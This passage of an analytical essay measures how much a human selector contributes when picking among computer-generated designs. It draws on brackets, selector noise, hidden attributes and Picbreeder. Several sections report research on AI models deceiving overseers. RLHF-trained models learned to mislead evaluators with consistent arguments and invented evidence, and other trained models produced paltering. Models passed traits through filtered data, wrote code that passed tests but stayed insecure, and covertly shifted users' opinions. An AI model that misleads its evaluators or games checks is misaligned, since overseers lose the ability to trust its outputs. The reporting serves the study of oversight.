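The *Shapley value* is a standard way to divide such a total. Each party's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. The engineer adds 0.91 bits when joining first and 1.73 when joining last, so the engineer's Shapley value is 1.32 bits. The program's is 8.41 bits, and the two add up to 9.73.

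The same method gives very different shares if one counts the chance of success directly, without taking logarithms:

| Order | Engineer's share of the bits | Engineer's share of the gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer joins first | 9% | 0.1% |
| Engineer joins last | 18% | 70% |
| Shapley average | 14% | 35% |

A client who pays only for satisfactory brackets would probably care more about the right-hand column. On that scale, the engineer who joins last raises the chance of success by 28.9 percentage points, more than twice the 12.5 points the program adds on its own. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts equally, so going from one success in 2,000 to one in 1,000 counts as much as going from a 40 percent chance to 80 percent.

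The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. The program needs both its programmers and a computer to do anything. With the same bracket and the same work by everyone, counting these as two parties instead of one lowers the engineer's share of the gain in chance of success from 35 percent to 23 percent and gives the programmers and the computer 38 percent each.

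## How much selection is lost to human error?

So far we have assumed that the engineer always picks the best of the four brackets. Real engineers sometimes miss it because of *selector noise*, the mismatch between how a selector ranks options and how well they meet the selector's own goals. Noise makes the human's part of the optimization even smaller, but it also affects the program's part.

### What a less accurate selector gains

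Let ρ be the correlation between the selector's judgments and the true values of the options. It is 1 for a perfect selector and 0 for one who guesses. If values and judgments are both normally distributed, a selector with ρ = 0.5 picks the better of two random options two-thirds of the time.

An option that looks one standard deviation better than average to this selector is really only half a standard deviation better, on average. The best-looking of k options looks e_k standard deviations better than average, where e_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. If the true values have a standard deviation of σ, then

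expected gain over a random pick = ρ·σ·e_k

| Options (k) | Gain at ρ = 1 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.51σ | 0.21σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.77σ | 0.31σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.25σ | 0.50σ |

Doubling the selector's accuracy doubles the gain, but each doubling of the number of options adds less than the one before. A selector with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.77σ from ten options, half the 1.54σ that a perfect selector gains. It would need more than 500 options to gain 1.54σ.

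The loss is slightly larger in bits. For the four brackets, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the gain in expected optimization power from 1.56 bits to about 0.73. The KL divergence between the true values of chosen and unchosen brackets falls from 0.92 bits to about 0.20. If the errors come from a consistent preference, such as one for smooth curves, the engineer still shifts the distribution of brackets by 0.92 bits, but mostly towards smooth curves.

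### Noisy comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of such errors in 1927. Each look at an option gives an impression equal to its true value plus normally distributed noise, and the person picks the option with the higher impression. If a and b are the true values of two options and s is the standard deviation of the noise, then

chance of preferring A to B = Φ((a − b)/(s√2))

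where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model replaces this curve with a very similar one that is easier to compute, 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), with the values measured in suitable units. In both models, people rarely get a comparison wrong when the options are far apart, and they do no better than a coin toss when the options are equally good.

Accuracy depends on the options as well as the person. In Thurstone's model, a selector's accuracy is ρ = σ/√(σ² + s²), where σ is the real spread among the options and s is the noise in the person's judgment. If s is 1.73 times σ, ρ is 0.5. If the next set of options has half the spread, ρ falls to 0.28. The gain from selection falls by 72 percent, because the options differ less and the person judges them less accurately. If the program's score captures everything the engineer cares about, the best four of 8.6 billion brackets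 will be almost equally good, and even a careful engineer will choose among them more or less at random.

### Why the chosen option disappoints

Noise also makes the chosen option look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. In their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest one usually has a positive error.

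The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives really differ, though more slowly than the paper originally reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. This happens even though the decision maker picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time.

When a selector with ρ = 0.5 makes unbiased estimates of ten options, the option with the highest estimate looks 3.08σ better than average but is really 0.77σ better. The usual remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, here by three-quarters of the distance. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of estimates to determine how far to pull each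 one. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the remedy corrects how much the selector expects from the top option without changing which option that is.

The curse also affects the program, and more severely, because the program searches so much more. Suppose its score has a correlation of 0.5 with what the engineer wants, and that everything is normally distributed even at the extremes. The best of 8.6 billion shapes scores about 6.4 standard deviations (σ) above average, but its true value is about 3.2σ above. By the engineer's ranking, the program has about 11 bits of optimization power, rather than the 33 measured by the score. An inaccurate score also leaves more for the engineer to add by choosing, because the top four shapes still differ in true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.87σ. An engineer who could judge them perfectly would add another 0.9σ.

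### When more options give a worse result

With normally distributed noise and a fixed ρ, a longer list always helps a little. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, showed that this can fail when the noise has a long tail. They simulated 50 firms, on average half of them skilled, whose performance was skill (1 or 0) plus luck. In each period, new firms replaced the worst tenth.

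When each firm drew its luck once, from a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms among survivors kept rising. When the luck came from a distribution with a long tail, the proportion rose at first and then fell towards one half, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. With a long tail, luck that exceeds a very high threshold will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one, so a point of skill hardly improves a firm's chances. In this model, about 67 percent of firms with a performance above 1 are skilled, but only 53 percent of those above 10.

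Both conditions matter. When firms drew new luck in every period, selection kept improving the population even with a long tail, because each period was a fresh test. The model removes the worst firms repeatedly, while the engineer picks once. But when luck never changes, repeated removal only raises the standard for survival, much as a longer list raises the standard for being picked. An engineer should therefore worry about rare, huge errors that persist on a second look, such as a simulation fault that gives a few brackets impossible strength. A longer list makes it more likely that one of these brackets ranks first. Even so, selection in this model never does worse than picking at random.

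A longer list can also make the selector less accurate, for instance by leaving less time for each option or causing fatigue. Going from four options to ten improves the choice on average only if ρ stays above 67 percent of its former level, and the threshold for going from four to a hundred is 41 percent.

Research on choice overload does not establish that people fall below these levels. In a well-known experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, 30 percent of shoppers who saw a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 percent of those who saw 24, but an attempt to repeat the study in a German supermarket found no overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of a larger assortment was almost exactly zero, though results varied widely.

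Zhang and Xu note that even the meta-analyses seem to contradict one another. Overload appears more likely when the options are complex, the task is hard or people don't know what they want. However, most of these experiments recorded whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, which is poor evidence about ρ. In the studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed, the small assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34. By the formula, a shopper could lose about a third of their accuracy and still do as well with the larger assortment.

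### How accurately people choose

Studies of brainstorming come closer to measuring accuracy. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Rietzschel (2005) asked 138 students in Amsterdam to think of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then pick their best ideas. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility on five-point scales. On both scales, the ideas the students picked scored about the same as their average idea. Among students who worked alone, for example, the picked ideas averaged 1.50 for originality, compared with 1.56 for all ideas.

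Three students working alone produced a total of about 13 good ideas, while three working together produced 4, but the favourites of those who worked alone were no better. In a second experiment, 30 students chose from other people's ideas, and telling half of them to look for originality and feasibility made no difference. In a third, with 55 students, crossing out weak ideas first didn't help either, though these students were still fairly certain that they had picked their best idea.

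The participants' selections were close to random by the rater's standard, but they may have been applying a different one. The students in the second experiment reported that they had picked ideas they would like to see carried out. Later studies by Rietzschel and colleagues support this explanation, finding that people tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Explicitly asking for creative or original ideas made the selections more original, but people were less satisfied with them and the chosen ideas were rated less effective. Some of what looks like random error in selection therefore comes from choosers and raters having different goals.

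Deliberating doesn't reliably reduce selection errors. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments in which people told to use their intuition picked ideas that were more creative than average, while those told to deliberate did not.

Experts judging research ideas have a clearer goal, since an idea should lead to a good paper. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea for research on language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours, and 58 reviewers then scored the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had scored the ideas before the researchers carried them out.

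| Overall score (1 to 10) | Before the work | After the work | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The correlations estimate ρ directly, and they are close to zero. But with so few projects, the true correlation for human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later reviews are noisy too, which pulls the correlations towards zero.

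The difference in how far the scores fell is firmer evidence. The first reviewers often assumed a method would work, and they overrated the AI's ideas much more than the human ones. A bias that raises all of an AI's proposals equally does not affect a choice among them, but it could mislead someone deciding between an AI's proposal and their own.

Expertise may matter less when the computer does most of the searching. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023), 60 people guided a program that summarized news articles, adjusted the colours of photographs or simplified 3D models. In each round, they ranked four versions, and the program used the ranking to propose the next four. Novices did as well as experienced users on every measure of the result except the surface quality of the 3D models, which is hard to see. Experienced users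 were less satisfied, and those adjusting photographs went through more rounds.

This is weak evidence that the program does most of the optimization. Each task had only seven novices and six or seven experienced users, and nobody working on photographs or 3D models claimed to be an expert. The measures for photographs recorded how much the brightness and colours had changed, which is a poor indicator of whether the picture looked better.

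### Raising the selector's accuracy

A person who chooses badly at first glance can do better by looking at each option several times or comparing options in pairs. If the errors are independent, averaging four looks at each option raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.76. An engineer with time for forty looks would gain 1.16σ by looking at ten brackets four times each, slightly more than the 1.08σ from looking at forty brackets once each. Comparing every pair among ten brackets takes 45 comparisons and could raise ρ to about 0.8. Pairwise comparison also means people don't have to keep their scoring consistent from one option to the next.

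A panel helps in the same way, but only with errors its members don't share. If the members share half of the noise variance, even an unlimited panel can raise ρ from 0.5 to only about 0.63.

In one test, a panel chose no better than chance. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers pairs of published ideas and asked which had performed better in experiments. Each of the 45 pairs went to five researchers, who spent about nine minutes each on it, and the majority was right 48.9 percent of the time. On average, a researcher agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if all five had guessed at random. The researchers therefore seem to have shared some opinions that didn't make them more accurate. One may have been a preference for complicated mathematics, which often misled them.

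Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60 percent. But Wen and colleagues identified the best researchers by their results on the same pairs, so the optimizer's curse applies here too.

Tests raise accuracy more dependably. Suppose an engineer with ρ = 0.5 picks the three most promising of ten brackets, loads each until it breaks and keeps the best. If strength is all that matters and the test is exact, the gain is about 1.3σ instead of 0.77σ. But tests take work, and testing a research idea can take a hundred hours.

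AI can make predictions with less human effort. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4 percent of the pairs that the researchers judged and on 77 percent of a larger set. If the pairs were like random draws from a normal distribution, these figures would correspond to ρ values of about 0.44 and 0.75. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 percent for a much smaller model after similar training, and suggests using such models to shortlist ideas before anyone tries them.

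This kind of shortlist would probably improve the final choice, but it would also reduce the person's part in it. Measured by the number of options, choosing one idea from a hundred takes 6.6 bits of selection. If a model first cuts the hundred to four, it contributes 4.6 of those bits and leaves 2 for the person.

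## What happens to qualities the person cannot see?

Selector noise affects qualities that the engineer can at least partly judge, but some qualities don't appear on the screen at all. A bracket may look sound and still crack after a year of the pump's vibration. If the program simulates only steady loads, neither the picture nor the score shows this risk. The tendency to crack is then a *hidden attribute*, a property that matters to the engineer but can't be perceived when choosing.

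### How a choice changes an unseen quality

Split each proposal into its visible features v and a hidden attribute h. The engineer chooses by v alone, so once we know what the chosen bracket looks like, the fact that the engineer chose it tells us nothing more about h. Therefore

P(h | chosen) = sum over all v of P(h | v) × P(v | chosen)

The share of chosen brackets that crack is an average of the cracking rates for each appearance, weighted by how often the engineer picks that appearance. The engineer controls only the weights, since the cracking rates come from the generator.

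Suppose half of the program's designs are slender and half are bulky, and 10 percent of all its designs would crack. The engineer prefers slender brackets and picks one whenever the list of four contains one, which happens 15 times out of 16.

| Link between appearance and cracking | Slender designs that crack | Bulky designs that crack | Chosen designs that crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
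| Slender designs are weaker | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| Slender designs are stronger | 2% | 18% | 3% |

If a bracket's appearance is unrelated to whether it cracks, the engineer's choice shifts appearance by 0.66 bits and the cracking rate by zero. If slender designs are weaker, the choice raises the cracking rate from 10 to 17 percent, so choosing at random would have been safer. If they are stronger, the engineer avoids most of the cracks without knowing about them. The shift in a hidden attribute can never exceed the shift in the visible features, and here it is much smaller, at 0.03 bits when slender designs are weaker and 0.05 bits when they are stronger.

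When a hidden quality is negatively correlated with a visible one, choosing from a longer list lowers the hidden quality more. If appeal and durability are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.3, picking the most appealing of four brackets lowers durability by 0.31 standard deviations on average, and picking the most appealing of a hundred lowers it by 0.75. Noise in the engineer's judgment of appeal would reduce this loss, just as it reduces the gains on visible qualities.

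The program's much larger search can reduce durability far more. If its score has the same correlation of −0.3 with durability, the best of 8.6 billion shapes is about 1.9 standard deviations less durable than a random shape. If the score is unrelated to durability, the bracket is as likely to crack as a random shape, because neither the program nor the person has selected for durability.

### Undetectable, detectable and overlooked defects

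A defect is undetectable in principle if no test available before the choice would distinguish the defective proposal from a sound one. It is detectable with instruments if the eye misses it but a measurement would reveal it, as a vibration table would reveal a weak bracket. It is visible but overlooked if the selector could see it but doesn't notice it or doesn't look for it, as can happen with a bolt hole drawn too close to an edge.

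No selector can contribute any bits of selection against an undetectable defect. In the other two cases, the person could have selected against the defect to some extent but didn't, and might do so with better tools or more time. Most of the evidence on AI proposals concerns these two cases.

### Working code with security flaws

A program with a security flaw can do everything its user expects until somebody attacks it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

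Later experiments with newer models don't show the same decline. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and one without AI. All the developers knew the researchers would check whether their code worked and whether it was secure. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system for granting access without sharing a password. On that task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes.

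None of the code for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. This looks like the bracket example with no link, since Copilot doubled the visible success rate and left security about the same. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Of the 44 developers, 3 said the code they had written with Copilot was insecure and 8 said so of the code they had written alone, a difference that could be chance.

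A larger experiment had similar results. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Among working programs, the average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

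The results differed for individual flaws, though. About 40 percent of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19 percent of those written with Gemini. But roughly 95 percent of programs in both groups were open to forged requests, in which another website makes a user's browser send a command the user never intended. An assistant can therefore improve one quality the user doesn't check while leaving another unchanged.

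Instruments can detect many of these flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly available applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of high or critical severity, and at least one in 91 percent of the applications. The owners had put these applications online anyway. The audit included no human-written applications for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better.

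### Wrong answers that convince people

Security flaws are usually a by-product of making code work. Training language models to win people's approval can more directly make wrong answers harder to spot.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

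For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they approximated human approval by rewarding the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
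|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. After one kind of training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

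In the formula, training changed P(h | v), the link between how an answer looks and whether it is right. Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance because it started by defending one answer and ended with the other. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, so a coherent argument became a weaker sign that the answer was correct. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and errors misled people far less often.

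Most of these errors were visible, but the evaluators overlooked them. They had the passage in front of them, and the correct answers came from people who had read it without a time limit. The results may therefore not hold for evaluators with more time. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different kind of task. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of its responses the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. In a marketplace test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

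### Suggestions that change the chooser

The formula assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while they look at the proposals. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that this is often false.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and significantly more likely to hold that side's view afterwards.

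*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people across two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools while the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

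About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. By the option count, someone who rejects every suggestion has made as many choices as someone who accepts some. But a text with none of the assistant's words can still express an opinion that the assistant helped to form.

Anyone could read each suggestion, but the slant was in the series as a whole, and most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced. In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers told some people about the slant beforehand and others afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers: "nothing helped". The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

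Warnings have worked better in tasks with a right answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In two of them, people who knew the AI could make errors followed its bad advice less often. In the third, a warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone, but it didn't stop them from following wrong advice while the AI was helping.

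An assistant also affects which ideas a writer considers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant moved from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the ones it suggested. They may then never consider an argument that the assistant doesn't offer.

### Traits in data that looks harmless

The closest thing to an undetectable defect comes from experiments on training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues describe an effect they call *subliminal learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't in a plain number format and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before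 training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

More harmful traits also passed through filtering. A teacher model that had learned to write insecure code, and had become hostile in other ways as a side effect, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the 44 percent that were correct and that another model did not flag as suspicious, which amounts to about 1.2 bits of selection on what the filter could detect. This wasn't enough to remove the trait. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

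Across the experiments, neither people nor a language model could reliably find signs of the traits in the filtered data. For a single sequence of numbers, detection may be impossible in principle, since an ordinary model could have written the same sequence. One can test the whole set of 10,000 sequences by training a student model on it and questioning the student. This works only if the questions cover the trait the student picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

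Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that in open models it also depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also largely faded when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. The strongest results came from OpenAI's training service, whose method isn't public, so it is unclear how far LoRA explains them.

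### Making hidden attributes visible

An engineer who worries about cracks can test for them instead of relying on appearance. Suppose a vibration test catches 80 percent of the designs that would crack and passes all the sound ones, and the program replaces failed designs until four have passed. In the example where slender designs are weaker, the share of chosen brackets that crack falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent. Adding a second test of the same quality lowers the share to 0.8 percent if the two tests' misses are independent, but leaves it at about 4 percent if both tests miss the same designs.

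Telling the generator about the hidden attribute may also help. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), code by Claude Opus 4.5 was both correct and secure in 61 percent of tasks without a security reminder, and in 82 percent with one specific to the task. This difference is uncertain because there were only 28 tasks. More detailed requirements sometimes made the code too strict to work as specified. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".

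A check on one attribute can also hide a failure in another. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that a program can pass every security test by doing nothing, so the paper counts a program as a success only if it is secure and works. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same rule.

A check becomes less informative once the generator works to pass it. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble pieces of network data. All three passed every public test, yet most of the researchers' attacks on them succeeded. Another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote web software without tests, and 25 percent of attacks on it succeeded. When the model could repair its code until the tests passed, 42 percent succeeded. The tests checked whether the programs handled normal data correctly, but not whether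 they refused dangerous data.

Checks by the same system may also miss flaws that the system itself left. Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review the code from 38 of their developers' sessions and improve its security. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42 percent of the cases where a program failed to check that it had reached the right server. In the OAuth programs, it neither fixed nor mentioned three flaws that all of them had.

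Separating the checker from the generator helps to some extent. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), one agent writes the tests before another writes the code, so the tests can't repeat assumptions in the code. But if both agents run on the same model, both may miss the same attack. Deng and colleagues went further and used two agent systems with models from different companies, each with two sets of auditing instructions. These produced 11,150 raw reports, including many duplicates, which an AI validator and two human reviewers helped reduce to 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities.

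The bracket program could simulate the vibration test. But if the program overestimates how well the metal resists fatigue, a weak bracket will look sound to the engineer in both the score and the simulation. Shaking a real bracket until it breaks would expose the error, because the metal's behaviour doesn't depend on the program's assumptions.

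## Do small choices add up over many rounds?

An engineer who chooses once among four brackets supplies at most 2 bits of selection. But designers often pick a draft, ask for variations on it, and repeat until they are satisfied. If each pick adds to the ones before it, the human contribution can become large.

Suppose a person picks one of 16 options in each of twenty rounds. Each pick supplies 4 bits by the option count and 2.65 bits by the KL divergence, so the total is 80 bits by the first measure and about 53 by the second. Looking at all 320 options takes less than an hour at ten seconds each. To supply 80 bits in a single choice, the person would need a list of 2^80 options, or about 1.2 × 10^24. To match the 53 bits of divergence in a single choice, they would need about 24 quadrillion options, which would take more than seven billion years to look at at the same pace.

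These totals describe the whole series of picks. The final design may carry fewer bits, because different series can lead to the same design. The number of possible designs also limits how many bits it can carry. If there are 2^33 possible brackets, the final one can carry at most 33 bits, however many rounds the engineer takes.

John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* makes a similar point about finding collaborators. Someone who wants a person above the median in each of k unrelated skills has to test about 2^k people. Testing everyone on Earth gives only about 34 bits of selection. Training scales better because the time to teach two skills is the sum of the times for each, not the product. Wentworth suggests that organizations still mostly select because they would need a test to know whether training works, and once they have a test, they can use it to select. Selecting probably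 takes less effort when a few bits are enough.

Choosing in rounds is more like training, because it can keep the gains from earlier rounds. To find a design in the top sixteenth on each of twenty unrelated qualities in a single round, a person would have to look at about 2^80 designs. Improving one quality per round would take about 320 designs in total, provided that later rounds don't undo earlier gains.

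### When choices accumulate

Animal breeders relied on small choices adding up long before computers existed. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that nature supplies small variations and breeders add them up in directions useful to them. He thought many of the variations were too slight for an untrained eye to notice.

The *breeder's equation* predicts how far one generation of selection will move a trait:

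R = h² × S

S is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of their whole generation. R is the average of their offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit. If hens average 2 kg, the chosen parents average 2.1 kg and h² is 0.5, the next generation will average 2.05 kg. Twenty such generations would add 1 kg, as long as h² stays at 0.5 and the breeder can still find parents 0.1 kg above their generation's average.

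With computer-made designs, h² can be 1, because the program can copy the chosen design exactly and vary the copy. Suppose each round's variations spread around the last choice with a standard deviation of σ, and the person always picks the best of 16. Each round then gains 1.77σ, and twenty rounds gain 35σ. If the program went back to the original design every time, the best of the 320 variations would gain only 2.9σ.

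The natural baseline is twenty rounds of random picking, which would scatter the designs around the starting point with a standard deviation of 4.5σ. A gain of 35σ is almost eight of these standard deviations. Random picking would do as well about once in 700 trillion attempts, so the gain represents about 49 bits of optimization power.

Noise in the selector's judgments slows this progress but doesn't stop it. A person whose judgments correlate at 0.5 with the true values gains 18σ in twenty rounds, half as much as a perfect selector. But their optimization power is about 15 bits, compared with 49 for the perfect selector, because the number of bits grows roughly with the square of the distance. Changing one's mind also slows progress. Someone who picks the slimmest design in fifteen rounds and the bulkiest in five gets only as far as they would in ten consistent rounds.

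The generator also has to keep producing variation in the chosen direction. Blind mutation spreads evenly around the last choice, so any steady movement comes from the person. An optimizing generator may instead pull the design back towards whatever scores well on its own measure. Suppose the engineer always picks the bracket with the most room for a spanner, but the program removes half of the extra room before the next round to save weight. The extra room then levels off at about 3.5σ, a tenth of what the same picking would have gained over twenty rounds of blind mutation. The engineer could add spanner room to the program's score, but that would be setting a goal rather than picking.

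An optimizing generator can also add bits of optimization in every round. If it narrows billions of new variations down to four each time, its contribution grows in proportion to the engineer's, and their shares of the total stay the same. The human contribution can therefore become large over many rounds, but the human's share rises only if the generator does less of the optimizing in each round.

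### Breeding pictures by eye

In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins described a program he wrote that demonstrated this kind of accumulation. It drew branching stick figures called biomorphs, and he picked one from each generation as the parent of the next. In the 1990s, the artist Karl Sims built exhibits where museum visitors bred pictures, and later virtual creatures, by choosing among several displays.

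In this method, interactive evolution, populations are small because a person can compare only as many pictures as fit on a screen, and sessions are short because people soon get tired. Hideyuki Takagi put a normal session at 10 to 20 rounds in a 2001 survey of the field, according to *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). If a person picks one of 15 pictures each round, a session supplies 39 to 78 bits by the option count.

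Secretan and colleagues built Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, to get past this limit. A small neural network draws each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. The user sees 15 pictures and picks one or more as parents. The program then makes 15 new pictures by randomly changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding parts. When a user publishes a picture, other people can "branch" it, or continue breeding from it.

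Published pictures took an average of 20.3 rounds in their final session. With one pick per round, that is 79 bits by the option count and 52 by the KL divergence. The average picture also had ancestors from about ten earlier sessions, often run by different people. Including those sessions, it took 151 rounds, which is about 590 bits by the option count and 387 by the KL divergence.

The averages cover a wide range of session lengths. Half of the sessions lasted 11 rounds or fewer, but *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports one of 765 rounds in the site's records. Judging by the number of options offered, that session's user could have supplied almost 3,000 bits.

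Secretan and colleagues also bred pictures by picking at random, for about as many rounds as real users took. The results had symmetry and repeated patterns but didn't look like anything recognizable, while people using the same program had produced faces, fish, insects and landscapes. Picking at random loses nearly everything of interest in Picbreeder, although it hardly makes the engineer's bracket worse.

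If the baseline is random coloured points instead, the software's use of this kind of network still narrowed the possibilities far more than the users' choices did. Specifying a picture of 500 by 400 points one point at a time takes 4.8 million bits, but a typical Picbreeder network takes only a few thousand. However, nearly everything excluded this way was visual noise, which nobody would have published.

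More rounds didn't reliably make pictures more popular, either. The number of rounds behind a picture had a correlation of only 0.088 with its average rating from other users. The top-rated pictures averaged 154 rounds, compared with 151 for all pictures. The networks did grow steadily, with a correlation of 0.97 between their number of connections and the number of rounds, but successive users may have wanted different things from the added structure. Users had also already judged each of these pictures worth publishing, which makes differences in quality harder to detect.

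On the Living Image Project, another website, visitors with different aims voted together on which pictures should breed, and each round needed 300 votes. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, the project had completed 25 rounds, only slightly more than the average Picbreeder user completed in one session. Secretan and colleagues note that the voters had no way to coordinate, so their choices could cancel out. Branching avoids this by letting each person evolve a separate copy toward their own aim.

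Branching from an earlier result can also save effort. One user bred a landscape from scratch in 40 rounds, and a second landscape branched from the first took 14 because it inherited the shoreline and skyline.

### Results that nobody was aiming for

One of Picbreeder's best-known pictures is a skull, which users reached in 74 rounds. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a direct search could find it again. For each of six published pictures, they replaced the human with a program that favoured whatever looked most like that picture. Each automated run used the same kind of networks and mutations as Picbreeder, but had a population of 150 instead of 15 and ran for up to 30,000 rounds.

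| Target | Rounds on Picbreeder | Successful automated runs, out of 20 | Average rounds when successful |
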